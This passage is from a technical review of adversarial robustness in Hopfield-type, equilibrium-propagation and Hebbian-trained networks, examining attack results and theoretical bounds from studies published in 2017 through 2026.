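where x is the image and the subscripts mark second derivatives. This doesn't become zero just because the network has settled, although it can if the units saturate.

To check for gradient masking, Mansingh and colleagues varied how many settling steps the attacker could differentiate through. They reasoned that masking would make the network look more robust as it settled. Instead, the attack grew stronger from 10 steps onward and levelled off at 60 to 70. This makes progressive masking less likely, but an attack on a half-settled network should be weaker anyway, because it targets an unfinished prediction.

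They also argue that AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, was about as effective as PGD. The suspicious CIFAR-10 figures weaken this argument. The CIFAR-100 results at 8/255 are a better sign. Square Attack alone left 24% accuracy and AutoAttack left 6%, so the gradients were evidently useful to the attacker.

An attack that bypasses the settling process would still be worth trying. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studied a different kind of classifier that also runs an optimisation loop on each image. PGD failed because the gradient vanished as it passed back through the loop. When the attacker bypassed the loop to calculate the gradient, accuracy on MNIST fell to as low as 9%.

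### Whether settling is the cause

Settling to a fixed point is not enough to make a model robust. Deep equilibrium models also settle to one, but Mansingh and colleagues report that they are not robust on their own and that researchers usually combine them with adversarial training.

Settling may not be necessary for robustness at test time. *Distilled Feedforward Networks Are As Robust as Energy-Based Models*, a follow-up from 2025, trained feedforward networks to copy the resting states of EP networks. The copies were about as robust as the originals to white-box and black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and much faster. The robustness of EP networks therefore seems to lie in the function they learn, which a network without feedback can also compute. It could come from the training rule, from settling during training, or from other design differences, such as the ordinary CNN's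 use of batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity.

Mansingh and colleagues propose an explanation based on basins of attraction. For a random change of size ε, the share of inputs that end up in a different basin typically grows as ε^α, and they expect local learning and feedback to increase α. They left measuring α to future work. Even a high α would not show that the basin boundary is far from the inputs, because α describes how intricate the boundary is.

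No other group seems to have repeated these attacks with a larger budget. Mansingh and colleagues hoped that special hardware would one day make EP practical on ImageNet. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier have since used EP to train another type of energy-based network on ImageNet (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, 2026), so a robustness test at that scale should now be feasible.

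### SoftHebb: prototypes with a mild softmax

Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, tested a network that has prototype-like weights but doesn't settle. It scales each image x to length 1 and passes it to 2,000 hidden neurons. Neuron k has the weight vector w_k, and its overlap with the image is u_k = w_k·x. The neurons compete through a softmax, and their weights change by a local rule:

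$$y_k=\frac{b^{\,u_k+w_{0k}}}{\sum_l b^{\,u_l+w_{0l}}},\qquad \Delta w_k=\eta\,y_k\,(x-u_k w_k)$$

Here w₀ₖ is the neuron's bias, b sets the steepness of the softmax and η is the learning rate. The rule moves each neuron's weights toward the image in proportion to the neuron's share y_k, and the subtracted term keeps each weight vector's length at 1. Under the assumptions of Moraitis and colleagues, each weight vector ends up pointing at the average of a cluster of images. Labels are used only afterwards, to train a linear classifier on the hidden layer's output.

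The softmax is not very steep. On MNIST b was 1,000, so an overlap of 0.9 counts twice as much as one of 0.8, compared with 34 times as much at n = 30. If one neuron matched the image perfectly and the other 1,999 had overlaps of 0.5, that neuron would get only 1.6% of the softmax total, assuming equal biases. Many prototypes therefore contribute to each decision, and the hidden layer is far from saturated.

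Moraitis and colleagues used PGD with 200 steps and five random restarts to attack SoftHebb and a backpropagation-trained network with 2,000 hidden ReLU units. On clean MNIST images, SoftHebb had 97.80% accuracy and the ReLU network 98.65%. Changing each pixel by up to 16/255 cut the ReLU network's accuracy to about 50%. SoftHebb fell to a similar level only at 64/255, where the ReLU network's accuracy was zero. SoftHebb also did better on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and with Gaussian noise on both datasets.

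The images that fooled SoftHebb often looked like the class it wrongly assigned them. In one example, a 4 turned into a 0. Krotov and Hopfield saw similar "ghost" digits at high n, but a steep energy is evidently not needed to produce them. Attacks on EP networks also produced changes that Mansingh and colleagues found meaningful. Neither the SoftHebb study nor the EP study had volunteers judge the images.

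### What the softmax control rules out

To find out what made SoftHebb robust, Moraitis and colleagues changed the weights and the activation function. They compared SoftHebb with k-means, a standard clustering method whose weights are also averages of similar images. Both had 100 hidden units, and the SoftHebb network had 91.06% accuracy on clean MNIST images.

| Hidden weights | With ReLU | With softmax |
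|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 2,000 units | About 50% at 16/255 | 94.38% clean; less robust than SoftHebb |
| K-means, 100 units | 90.61% clean; less robust than SoftHebb | 53.64% clean; not attacked |
| SoftHebb, 2,000 units | Not tested | About 50% at 64/255 |

Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in the data, reached 82.74% clean accuracy with ReLU and was also less robust than SoftHebb.

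In the softmax control, a backpropagation-trained network with a softmax hidden layer was less robust than SoftHebb. Moraitis and colleagues conclude that SoftHebb's robustness comes from its learned weights, not its activation function. But the softmax could still matter in combination with prototype-like weights. The k-means result suggests it might, since k-means weights are also prototypes but were less robust than SoftHebb when used with ReLU. The missing test is SoftHebb's own weights with ReLU and a retrained linear classifier.

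Poor training may also explain some of the control's weakness under attack. On Fashion-MNIST its clean accuracy was 75.90%, against 87.46% for SoftHebb, and longer training didn't help. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022), which extends SoftHebb to several layers, reports that softmax activations harm backpropagation training, so it uses ReLU in its comparison networks.

All the SoftHebb attacks relied on gradients. The hidden layer is unlikely to mask gradients, but the classifier on top could still saturate, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful check. *Toward Spiking Neural Network Local Learning Modules Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also found that locally trained networks resist gradient-based attacks better than backpropagation-trained ones, but it stresses the limits of those attacks. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025),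 networks trained one layer at a time, with constraints on the geometry of each layer's output, were more robust than networks trained end to end. These studies make it more plausible that local training improves robustness, but they don't replicate the SoftHebb result.

### The Krotov-Hopfield learning rule

Krotov and Hopfield also developed a local learning rule, which is easy to confuse with their DAM. Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, rank the hidden neurons by how strongly they respond to an image. In its simplest form, the rule is SoftHebb's with a different factor in front:

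$$\Delta w_k\propto g_k\,(x-u_k w_k)$$

The factor g_k is 1 for the strongest neuron, −Δ for a runner-up and 0 for all others. The strongest neuron's weights move toward the image and the runner-up's move away, which stops neurons from all learning the same pattern. On MNIST, Δ was 0.4.

A DAM's energy governs the states of the neurons while the memories stay fixed. The learning rule has a similar function, but that function governs changes in the connections, as Stern and Shea-Brown (2020) explain in *Network Dynamics Governed by Lyapunov Functions*. A network can therefore use the rule without a steep energy.

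The rule doesn't produce pure prototypes. Some weight vectors resemble training images, while others detect a corner or a slanted line, and many neurons contribute to classifying each digit. Krotov and Hopfield mention one possible benefit against attackers, though they did not test it with an attack. Pixels at the edge of MNIST images are nearly always blank, yet ordinary training leaves large weights on them. If an attacker changes 200 such pixels by 0.1 each, matching the signs of the weights, a neuron's input shifts by 20 times the average magnitude of those weights. The local rule brings these weights to zero, so the same change has no effect.

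In *Neuromodulation via Krotov-Hopfield Improves Accuracy and Robustness of RBMs*, Tambaş, Subaşı and Kabakçıoğlu (2025) applied the Krotov-Hopfield rule to restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), which have one visible layer, one hidden layer, and an energy that contains only products of pairs of units. They alternated the rule with standard training steps and gradually phased it out.

"Robustness" in the paper's title means that the result depends less on the random starting weights and that the network overfits less. With 500 hidden units and the shortest sampling procedure, a standard RBM classified 94.6% or 92.0% of MNIST validation images correctly, depending on how the weights were initialised. With the added rule, the figures were 95.6% and 96.5%. The term does not refer to resistance to noise or attack, so the study is not evidence for or against adversarial robustness.

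### What is left for steepness to explain

SoftHebb and the EP network are evidence that resisting small attacks doesn't require a steep energy. The advantage at n = 30 could come mainly from the prototypes, and steepness could matter because it leads to prototypes during training. But neither study varied steepness while keeping the weights fixed, so a steep energy could still add robustness beyond what the prototypes provide.

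In their work on the learning rule, Krotov and Hopfield froze the hidden weights, raised the hidden activations to different powers and retrained only the top layer for each power. The error on clean MNIST images was lowest at a power of about 4.5, which corresponds to an interaction order of 5.5. Attacking these networks, with and without gradients, would complete the necessary experiment by showing how much steepness contributes to robustness when the hidden weights stay the same.

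## Theories of why the prototype regime should resist attack, 2024 to 2026

If a network is simple enough, theorists can calculate where a basin of attraction ends. They don't have to search for its edge with an attack, so a flat gradient can't distort the answer. Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, made this calculation for one kind of attack and used the same model to explain why prototypes should make a network robust. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, bounded the number of bits that an adversary may flip while a network is recalling a memory.

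### A teacher and a student

The teacher is a Hopfield network that stores one hidden pattern, ξ*, a random list of N values of +1 and −1. It generates M random examples, with lower-energy states more likely. A temperature sets how noisy the examples are. The student sees only the examples and has to infer ξ*.

By Bayes' rule, the student's guesses follow the energy function of a second Hopfield network. The examples are that network's stored memories, and the guess is its state. Inferring the pattern therefore works like recall, in which the state moves to lower energy. In the comparison with the classifier of Krotov and Hopfield, the examples correspond to the learned memories and the guess to an image together with its label.

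If the teacher adds little noise, every example closely resembles ξ*, and the student can succeed by settling on any of them. Thériault and Tantari call this "example retrieval" and compare it to the prototype regime.

If there is a lot of noise, a single example reveals almost nothing about ξ*. In their simulated attacks, with 1,024 neurons, the share of neurons at which an example matches ξ* typically differs from 50% by about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for two unrelated patterns. But enough examples together create an energy minimum at ξ*, and the student can settle there even though ξ* doesn't closely resemble any of them. This is signal retrieval, which they compare to the feature regime.

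A student given noisy examples can also settle on one of them and learn nothing about ξ*. The attack is designed to cause this failure.

### How much an attacker can copy

The attacker starts from the right answer, ξ*, and overwrites a fraction ε of its entries with those of one noisy example. Since the example is almost unrelated to ξ*, about half of the copied entries match ξ* and half don't, so their contributions to the overlap with ξ* cancel. The altered state's overlap, divided by N, is then 1 − ε with ξ* and ε with the example.

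The pull toward each of them is the slope of the energy, so it grows with the overlap raised to the power n − 1. At zero temperature, the student returns to ξ* if

$$\varepsilon^{\,n-1}<\eta\alpha\,(1-\varepsilon)^{\,n-1}$$

Taking the root of both sides and solving for ε gives the largest attack that the student can tolerate:

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{c}{c+1},\qquad c=(\eta\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}$$

The number α measures how many examples there are, and η measures how informative they are:

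$$\alpha=\frac{M\,(n/2+1)!}{N^{n/2}},\qquad \eta=\frac{2\beta_*^2}{(1-2\beta_*)^2}\ \text{ for } n=4$$

Here β* is one divided by the teacher's temperature. The expression for η differs at other values of n. The formula applies when the teacher uses n = 2 and the student uses an even n of 4 or more. The product ηα is the depth of the energy minimum that all the examples together create at ξ*, divided by the depth of the minimum at a single example.

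For n = 4, c is the cube root of ηα. If ηα is 1/8, c is 1/2 and ε* is 1/3. If ηα is 1, c is 1 and ε* is 1/2. If ηα is 8, c is 2 and ε* is 2/3. With 1,024 neurons and η = 1, these cases require about 22,000, 175,000 and 1.4 million examples, respectively. Half of the copied entries don't change anything, so tolerating ε = 1/2 means tolerating flips in a quarter of the entries.

As n grows with ηα fixed, c approaches 1 and ε* approaches 1/2:

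| ηα | ε* at n = 4 | ε* at n = 10 | ε* at n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 51.8% |

A steeper energy helps the student if the minimum at ξ* is the shallower of the two, and hurts it if that minimum is deeper. In the limit, depth no longer matters, and the student settles into the closer minimum, as in a nearest-prototype classifier.

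Keeping ηα fixed is unrealistic at high n, however, because the number of examples has to grow as N^(n/2). For 784 neurons and n = 30, even α = 1 would require about 10³⁰ examples. Thériault and Tantari don't work out how ε* changes with n when the number of examples is fixed, but it can be calculated from their model. With 1,024 neurons, 175,000 examples and the same noise as in their simulations, ε* falls from 50% at n = 4 to 27% at n = 6 and 20% at n = 8. In this feature-like regime, then, raising n without adding data makes the student easier to fool. This is because the energy minimum at ξ* comes from many tiny overlaps, which a high power makes negligible, while the minimum at a single example comes from one perfect match and keeps its full depth.

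Steepness also limits how wrong a student's starting guess can be. When the teacher and student both use n = 2 and have enough examples, the student can find ξ* from any starting point. When n is 3 or more, Thériault and Tantari expect the student to succeed only if its starting guess is already partly right.

To check the formula, they simulated a student with n = 4, N = 1,024 and η = 1 at zero temperature, averaging over 100 student patterns. The edge of the basin was close to ε* for a typical example, and the formula was still a decent approximation when the attacker copied from the example most similar to ξ*.

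Random changes of this size are far less effective. They create a pull toward any particular example that is only about 1/33,000 of the pull at a perfect match. The model therefore reproduces the familiar gap between the effects of random changes and those an attacker chooses.

It also suggests why larger networks are often harder to fool. All the examples help keep the student at ξ*, while the attack uses only one of them, so adding examples makes the student harder to attack. The examples correspond to a network's weights, so Thériault and Tantari propose testing whether attacks on real networks also rely on only a few weights.

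Unlike Krotov and Hopfield's energy, the energy in this model leaves out products in which the same neuron appears more than once. In a large network, the omission makes no difference for a state that closely matches a memory, but it matters for a state that has only tiny overlaps with the memories, and signal retrieval depends on those tiny overlaps. The formula therefore can't give a numerical prediction for the 2017 networks, even in the feature regime.

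### The argument about prototypes

The formula for ε* assumes that the examples barely resemble ξ*, so it doesn't cover the prototype regime. For that regime, Thériault and Tantari argue in words that if every example is a good copy of ξ*, an attacker who pushes the student toward one of them only pushes it toward the right answer. They conclude that example retrieval is robust by definition, and that this clarifies why Krotov and Hopfield's networks resist attack at high n.

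This works only because there is a single hidden pattern. Suppose instead that there are two unrelated patterns, A and B, each with its own set of near-perfect examples. The student starts at A, and the attacker copies a fraction ε of the entries from an example of B. If the minimum at A is R times as deep as the one at B, the student returns to A when

$$\varepsilon^{\,n-1}<R\,(1-\varepsilon)^{\,n-1}$$

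This is the earlier condition with R in place of ηα. If the two minima are equally deep, the student switches to B at ε = 1/2 for every n. If A's minimum is eight times as deep, the limit is 67% at n = 4 and 52% at n = 30. Prototypes therefore don't make a network immune, and steepness alone doesn't raise the limit above 50%.

A's distance from B protects it. To get halfway between two unrelated patterns, an attacker must flip a quarter of the entries, which people would notice in an image. But prototypes of different digits share their blank background and often some strokes. If two of them differ at 196 of 784 pixels, 98 flips are enough, and if they differ at 50 pixels, 25 are enough.

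The argument does show that in the prototype regime only stored examples of other classes can mislead the student, whereas in the feature regime any stored example can. With many classes this is a small gain. If a network has 2,000 prototypes spread evenly over ten digits, 1,800 still belong to a wrong digit. The 2017 results don't support immunity either, since the white-box attack on the n = 30 network changed almost every label.

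Thériault and Tantari acknowledge that their teacher has only one pattern, and that a fuller account of attacks that cause misclassification would need at least two. In their model, a successful attack leaves the student on a noisy example that belongs to no class. They suggest extending the calculation with methods developed for restricted Boltzmann machines.

Thériault's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, repeats both the derivation and this caveat. It does analyse teachers with several patterns, but for restricted Boltzmann machines, where a student learns several unrelated patterns as well as separate one-pattern students would. That result is about learning from examples, not resisting an attack, and the thesis doesn't extend it to dense Hopfield networks.

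Thériault and Tantari (2025), in *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, cite adversarial robustness as a reason for the renewed interest in these networks, but they don't attack the classifier they train. Their model is still useful here because it scales every image and memory to length 1, which makes the memory with the largest overlap the nearest one. With 1,000 memories, the model classified 96% of MNIST test images correctly, and about 98% of its decisions matched the class of the most similar memory.

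An exact margin for the nearest-memory rule would therefore describe the model well on clean images, but it might describe attacked images less well. The model's match with the rule was about 99% for images it classified correctly but only about 70% for those it got wrong, and an attacker looks for images that the model misclassifies.

### Flipping bits during recall

Gaikwad considers a network that stores P patterns and has already partly recalled one of them, the target. In each round an adversary flips up to ρN bits that are currently correct. The network then updates every neuron once, in random order. Gaikwad looks for the largest ρ at which the network still recovers the target.

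It assumes that the patterns are well separated, meaning that whenever the state's overlap with the target is at least γ (as a fraction of N), its overlap with every other pattern stays below a limit smaller than γ. Many small overlaps can still add up in a network that stores many patterns, so it also assumes that the combined influence of all the other patterns on any neuron is weaker than the target's. The number of patterns must also be at most N^(n−1)/(2n(n−1)).

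Under these conditions, each sweep should correct at least a fraction r of the wrong bits on average. The main theorem says that recall succeeds if the adversary flips less than half that fraction:

$$\rho<\frac{r}{2}=\frac12\left(\frac1n-\frac{2(n-1)P}{N^{n-1}}\right)$$

In a network with 784 neurons and 2,000 patterns, r is negative at n = 2 because the network is far over capacity, so there is no guarantee. The bound allows about 125 flips per sweep at n = 3, but only 13 at n = 30. When the load is very low, the bound is 1/6 at n = 3 and 1/60 at n = 30.

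Once capacity is no longer a problem, the guarantee shrinks as the energy gets steeper. The guarantee is only a lower limit on what the network can withstand, so this doesn't mean the network becomes more fragile. The decline may be an artefact of the proof. Gaikwad gives no derivation of the 1/n term, and the appendix shows that if the second assumption holds throughout, one sweep corrects every error at any n. The network then only has to stay above an overlap of γ after each attack, which requires ρ to be at most (1 − γ)/2 if it starts from perfect recall.

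### Three bounds and the measured thresholds

The appendix doesn't actually establish the bound in the main text. Its derivation first arrives at ρ < r(1 − γ)/2, which is stricter. It then drops the factor 1 − γ, although doing so enlarges the range that the theorem claims is safe. Finally, it rewrites the result as

$$\rho^*=\frac12\left(\gamma-\frac{n(n-1)P}{N^{n-1}}\right)$$

and describes this as the version in the theorem and the more conservative one. It is neither. At very low load and γ = 0.6, this formula gives 0.3 for every n, whereas the main theorem gives 0.167 at n = 3 and 0.017 at n = 30.

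The experiments help to sort this out. Gaikwad simulated networks with n = 3 and random patterns, started them at an overlap of 0.6 with the target, and let the adversary attack for ten rounds. The measured threshold is the ρ at which about half of 80 trials succeeded:

| Neurons | Patterns | r(1 − γ)/2 | Main-text bound, r/2 | Rewritten formula | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,250 | 0.063 | 0.157 | 0.285 | 0.16 |
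| 500 | 2,500 | 0.059 | 0.147 | 0.270 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.051 | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.063 | 0.157 | 0.285 | 0.18 |

The rewritten formula overestimates the threshold in all four cases, as Gaikwad also reports. The main-text bound is above the measured threshold in two of them, so it doesn't guarantee robustness for these networks. Only the stricter bound, r(1 − γ)/2, is below every measurement. Even that bound requires a starting overlap somewhat above γ, because a network that starts exactly at γ leaves the protected region with the first flipped bit.

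Gaikwad also compares the thresholds with ½(γ − (n − 1)b), where b is the largest overlap between any two stored patterns. This formula gives values from 0.064 to 0.132, all below the measured thresholds. The agreement is encouraging but isn't a proof, because the formula comes from the same unsupported rewriting.

The transition from recovery to failure is sharp. In the network with 500 neurons and 1,250 patterns, every trial succeeded up to ρ = 0.12 and none succeeded at ρ = 0.19 or above.

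### An adversary who aims at another memory

The strong adversary in these experiments flips the neurons that are hardest for the network to correct, while the weak one flips randomly chosen vulnerable neurons. Both reached the same thresholds in all four networks, and Gaikwad concludes that the size of the basin matters more than the adversary's strategy.

However, neither of Gaikwad's adversaries steers toward a particular wrong memory. If the overlap with the target starts at 0.6, each well-chosen flip lowers it and raises the overlap with an unrelated rival by the same amount. After a fraction ρ of the neurons has been flipped, the two overlaps are equal if 0.6 − 2ρ = 2ρ, or ρ = 0.15. An adversary that steers toward a rival should therefore succeed just above 0.15 in a lightly loaded network, regardless of the number of neurons. Both of Gaikwad's adversaries needed 0.18 against the network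 with 1,000 neurons.

The difference is larger when the network starts from perfect recall. Steering it then requires flipping 25% of the bits, again the halfway point. In Gaikwad's tests of random damage, lightly loaded networks recovered about half the time with 40% of their bits wrong.

The proof that random patterns satisfy the assumptions has the same gap. It limits the state's overlap with any rival pattern to 4√(ln N/N), about 0.015 for a million neurons, but this limit relies on the state being independent of the rivals. An adversary who knows the patterns can flip 20% of the bits toward one rival, which raises the overlap with that rival to 0.4 and leaves the overlap with the target at 0.6.

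Similar memories make recall harder even without an attacker. Gaikwad made a third of the patterns in a 500-neuron network similar by copying about a quarter of each one's entries from a single pattern. With 2,500 patterns and 20% random damage, recall fell from 100% to zero. This matters for image classifiers, whose prototypes resemble each other far more than random patterns do.

Gaikwad's tests on real images are less informative about attacks. A network with n = 3 that stored up to 1,000 black-and-white MNIST digits recovered its target in every trial, even with 45% of the pixels wrong. But converting the digits to black and white had made them almost identical, with an average overlap of 0.998. A trial needed only 95% of the pixels to match, so recalling the wrong digit would usually have counted as a success too. With 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, recall succeeded in 53% of trials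 at both 10% and 30% damage, which suggests that many of the stored photographs weren't stable memories.

### How these attacks differ from changing an image

In both theories, the attacker changes the network's state, and the network can then correct the changed entries. Krotov and Hopfield's classifier never updates the pixels, so it has to give the right label while the attacker's changes are still there.

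Neurons in both theories can also only be +1 or −1, so the smallest possible change takes an entry from one end of its range to the other. An attacker who can change grey levels can instead spread small changes over the whole image. Flipping a quarter of 784 pixels has an L2 size of 28, ten times that of changing every pixel by 0.1.

The margin depends mostly on where the attack starts. Thériault and Tantari start theirs from the hidden pattern, but a test image rarely matches any memory perfectly. In the earlier example of two memories that differ at 196 pixels, an image with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.5 was an L2 distance of 2.8 from the boundary. An attacker who starts from one of the memories and can use grey levels needs a change of L2 size 14. Prototypes can therefore be far from the decision boundary while many of the images they classify are close to it.

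## Attacks on Hopfield-type models in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Bogakovskaya, Fanaskov and Oseledets published the most direct follow-up to the 2017 experiments, *Dynamics of modern Hopfield networks*. They attacked Hopfield classifiers using projected gradient ascent, another name for PGD, and compared their robustness with that of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary fully connected networks. Some Hopfield architectures withstood the attack better than the MLPs and others did not, so a Hopfield design doesn't make a classifier robust by itself.

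The abstract gives no datasets, attack sizes or accuracies, so the size of the advantage is unclear. It also mentions no gradient-free attack, so the better architectures could have had either wider margins or gradients that were less useful to an attacker.

Bogakovskaya and colleagues also found that even the robust networks' basins of attraction were much more complex than an MLP's decision boundaries. This is compatible with their robustness, because an attack searches only a small region around each test image, while most of a basin may lie far from any image. Complex basins far from the data matter more for rubbish images. Such basins also fit poorly with the 2017 picture of meaningful paths between classes, although Krotov and Hopfield's classifier made a single update and never settled into a basin.

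### Bounded and rectified activations

The state's path depended on the activation function. With bounded functions, Bogakovskaya and colleagues saw the state move in a nearly straight line to a memory vector that belonged to one class. They describe this as mean shift, a clustering procedure that repeatedly moves a point to a weighted average of the points around it.

The softmax update of a modern Hopfield network is an example. The weight of memory ξ for a state x can be rewritten as

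$$e^{\beta\,\xi\cdot x}=e^{\beta\lVert x\rVert^2/2}\;e^{\beta\lVert \xi\rVert^2/2}\;e^{-\beta\lVert x-\xi\rVert^2/2}$$

The first factor is the same for every memory, and so is the second if all memories have the same length. Both then cancel in the softmax, so the weights depend only on the distance between the state and each memory.

With rectified activations such as ReLU, the dynamics were unstable, and the direction of the state encoded the memory instead of its position. A network with two neurons shows how this can happen. Its state y changes according to

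$$\dot y=W\,g(y)-y+b$$

where W holds the connection weights, g is the activation function and b is a bias. Suppose each neuron excites the other with weight 2, b is zero and the state starts at (1, 0.5). With tanh, both neurons settle at about 1.9. With ReLU, the difference between them shrinks while their sum grows exponentially, so the state is about (15, 15) after three units of time and twenty times as long after three more. It never settles, but its direction does.

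If the class scores grow with the state, such a network's measured robustness could depend on when the classifier reads out its answer. AutoAttack's scale-independent loss would correct for that growth.

### Dead neurons and flat regions of energy

Two of the same researchers had already found a problem with the energy function of these networks. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Associative Memory and Dead Neurons*, studied the general energy that Krotov and Hopfield proposed in 2020:

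$$E(y)=(y-b)^{\top}g(y)-L(y)-\tfrac12\,g(y)^{\top}W\,g(y)$$

Here L is a function whose derivative is g. A neuron is dead if its state can move in some direction without changing the output of g. A ReLU neuron with a negative state is dead, because its output stays at zero if the state drops further. A sigmoid neuron is dead in practice once its output rounds to a constant.

The energy is exactly flat along such a direction. If the state moves by d and g stays constant, the first term of the energy rises by d·g. L also rises by d·g, because g is its slope, and the two cancel. The last term depends only on g and doesn't change. Softmax has a flat direction everywhere, since adding the same number to all its inputs leaves its output unchanged.

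In a flat region, the energy alone can't show where the network will settle or where a basin ends. Changing the bias of a dead neuron moves the resting state without changing its energy. Fanaskov and Oseledets conclude that the energy function often provides "a false comfort", especially because many models run for only one or a few steps.

A flat region in the energy doesn't make the network itself unstable. Direct analysis of the equation of motion showed that dead neurons don't disturb the others and that the dead neurons' states settle exponentially. If the resting state is stable, the whole flat region belongs to its basin of attraction, so the region can hold only one memory.

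An attacker who changes the starting state also can't tell from the gradient how close a dead neuron is to switching on. If a ReLU neuron stays dead while the network settles, the gradient with respect to its starting value is zero at both −0.3 and −3, although the neuron is ten times as far from switching on at −3.

Fanaskov and Oseledets propose alternative energies without these flat directions, including one that measures how far the state is from rest. They suggest that engineers could use such energies to shape basins and make memories more robust to attack, but they do not test this.

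### The bidirectional memory

In a series of papers, Ci Lin, Tet Yeap and Iluju Kiringa at the University of Ottawa report much stronger resistance to attack. Their networks use energies that multiply the states of only two layers at a time, so any robustness they have doesn't come from a steep energy.

The series builds on the Restricted Hopfield Network (RHN), which adds hidden layers to a Hopfield network. In *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2026) describe RHNs as strongly resistant to adversarial attack but hard to extend to continuous, high-dimensional data. They cite their own 2025 conference paper for the claim of resistance.

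They train RHNs with the Subspace Rotation Algorithm (SRA), which uses no gradients. It runs the stored patterns through the network, measures how the outputs correlate with the desired ones, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the rotation that best aligns them. It then applies that rotation to the weights. The weight matrix stays orthogonal throughout, so it doesn't stretch signals passing through it.

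*Robust Bidirectional Associative Memory via Regularization Inspired by the Subspace Rotation Algorithm* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) extended the method to a memory that stores pairs of patterns and recalls either pattern from the other. One task paired Chinese characters in regular script with the same characters in seal script. Every pixel was either +1 or −1.

They also trained the memory by backpropagation with two added penalties. One keeps the weights close to orthogonal, and the other aligns the gradient of the loss with the input pattern. With 100 pairs, the mean squared error of the recalled seal-script character after an attack on the regular-script one was:

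| Attack | SRA | Orthogonality penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.057 | 1.468 | 0.000 |
| BIM | 1.842 | 1.937 | 0.062 |
| PGD | 1.647 | 2.304 | 1.258 |

FGSM is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, BIM repeats it in smaller steps, and PGD adds a random start to BIM. Each wrong pixel in a black-and-white pattern adds 4 to the total error, so an average error of 2 per pixel means that about half the pixels are wrong, as they would be in a random guess. The network with both penalties got none of the pixels wrong under FGSM but about 31% wrong under PGD.

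The perfect score under FGSM overstates the network's worst-case robustness. The mean squared change to the input was 1.21, so the attack moved each pixel by 1.1. Moving each pixel by 1 is enough to turn any of the 100 patterns into the same uniform grey image. A deterministic network gives only one output for that image, so it can be right for at most one pair. FGSM therefore missed successful adversarial inputs that required smaller changes than the ones it tried.

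The alignment penalty may explain this. If the gradient points along the pattern, a one-step attack on the same loss adds 1.1 to the +1 pixels and subtracts 1.1 from the −1 pixels. This attack is very weak because it only scales the original pattern to 2.1 times its strength.

Lin and colleagues trained a variant with opposite alignments at its two ends, and its results support this explanation. With 100 pairs, its FGSM error was zero when the attack started from the end where the gradient was trained to point along the pattern, and 1.663 when it started from the other end. But alignment isn't the whole explanation, because in a test with 50 pairs, a network with near-perfect alignment but no orthogonality penalty had an FGSM error of about 1.9.

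BIM and PGD made almost equal mean squared changes, at 0.755 and 0.782, but PGD produced twenty times the error. This is another sign that the gradient at the clean pattern was misleading.

A similar problem appears across the experiments with 50 pairs. In one, PGD changed the input to the network with both penalties by a mean square of 1.645, and the recall error was 0.168. In another, a change of 0.711 produced an error of 1.205. An attacker who can make the larger change should do at least as well as one limited to the smaller change, so the first attack was probably far from the strongest possible.

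The PGD settings are also hard to reconcile with the results for 100 pairs. The published examples limit the change to 0.8 per pixel, which caps the mean squared change at 0.64, but all the PGD changes in those results are larger. The examples also use a step of 2, so a single step can move a pixel from one edge of the permitted range to the other.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that existing gradient attacks may not suit a recurrent memory, and they plan to design attacks for it. Their results do support the narrower conclusion that memories trained with ordinary backpropagation failed under every attack in the 50-pair test, including plain Gaussian noise, and that orthogonal weights considerably improved recall under noise.

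### The convolutional version and its borrowed attacks

The 2026 model, the Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Network (CRHN), stores colour photographs from the STL dataset at 96 by 96 pixels. A convolutional encoder turns an image into a code, and a sign function sets each entry of the code to +1 or −1. A Restricted Hopfield Network (RHN) corrects the code, and a decoder turns it back into an image. The network repeats this cycle until the image stops changing.

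Lin and colleagues compared the CRHN with a modern Hopfield network and a predictive coding network, in which each layer predicts the activity of the one below and recall reduces the prediction errors. All three memorised the same images. Each attack could change a pixel value by up to 0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1. That equals 0.3 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the 8/255 that is common in tests on colour photographs. The mean squared errors of the recalled images included:

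| Attack and number of stored images | Modern Hopfield | Predictive coding | CRHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from a random start, 50 images | 0.056 | 0.079 | 0.0002 |
| FGSM, 50 images | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.034 |
| PGD, 50 images | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.021 |
| FGSM, 100 images | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.005 |
| PGD, 100 images | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.006 |
| DI-FGSM, 100 images | 0.174 | 0.158 | 0.021 |

DI-FGSM randomly transforms the image between steps so that the attack transfers better to other models. It damaged the modern Hopfield network more than any other attack did. The network's error of 0.125 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.35, or 18% of the full range, compared with about 4% for the CRHN under the same attack.

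Lin and colleagues tested all three memories with transfer attacks. They computed the attacks on a separate convolutional autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and applied the resulting images to the memories. They explain that direct gradient attacks are less stable on recurrent, energy-based models. They used no gradients from the memories themselves and report no gradient-free attack.

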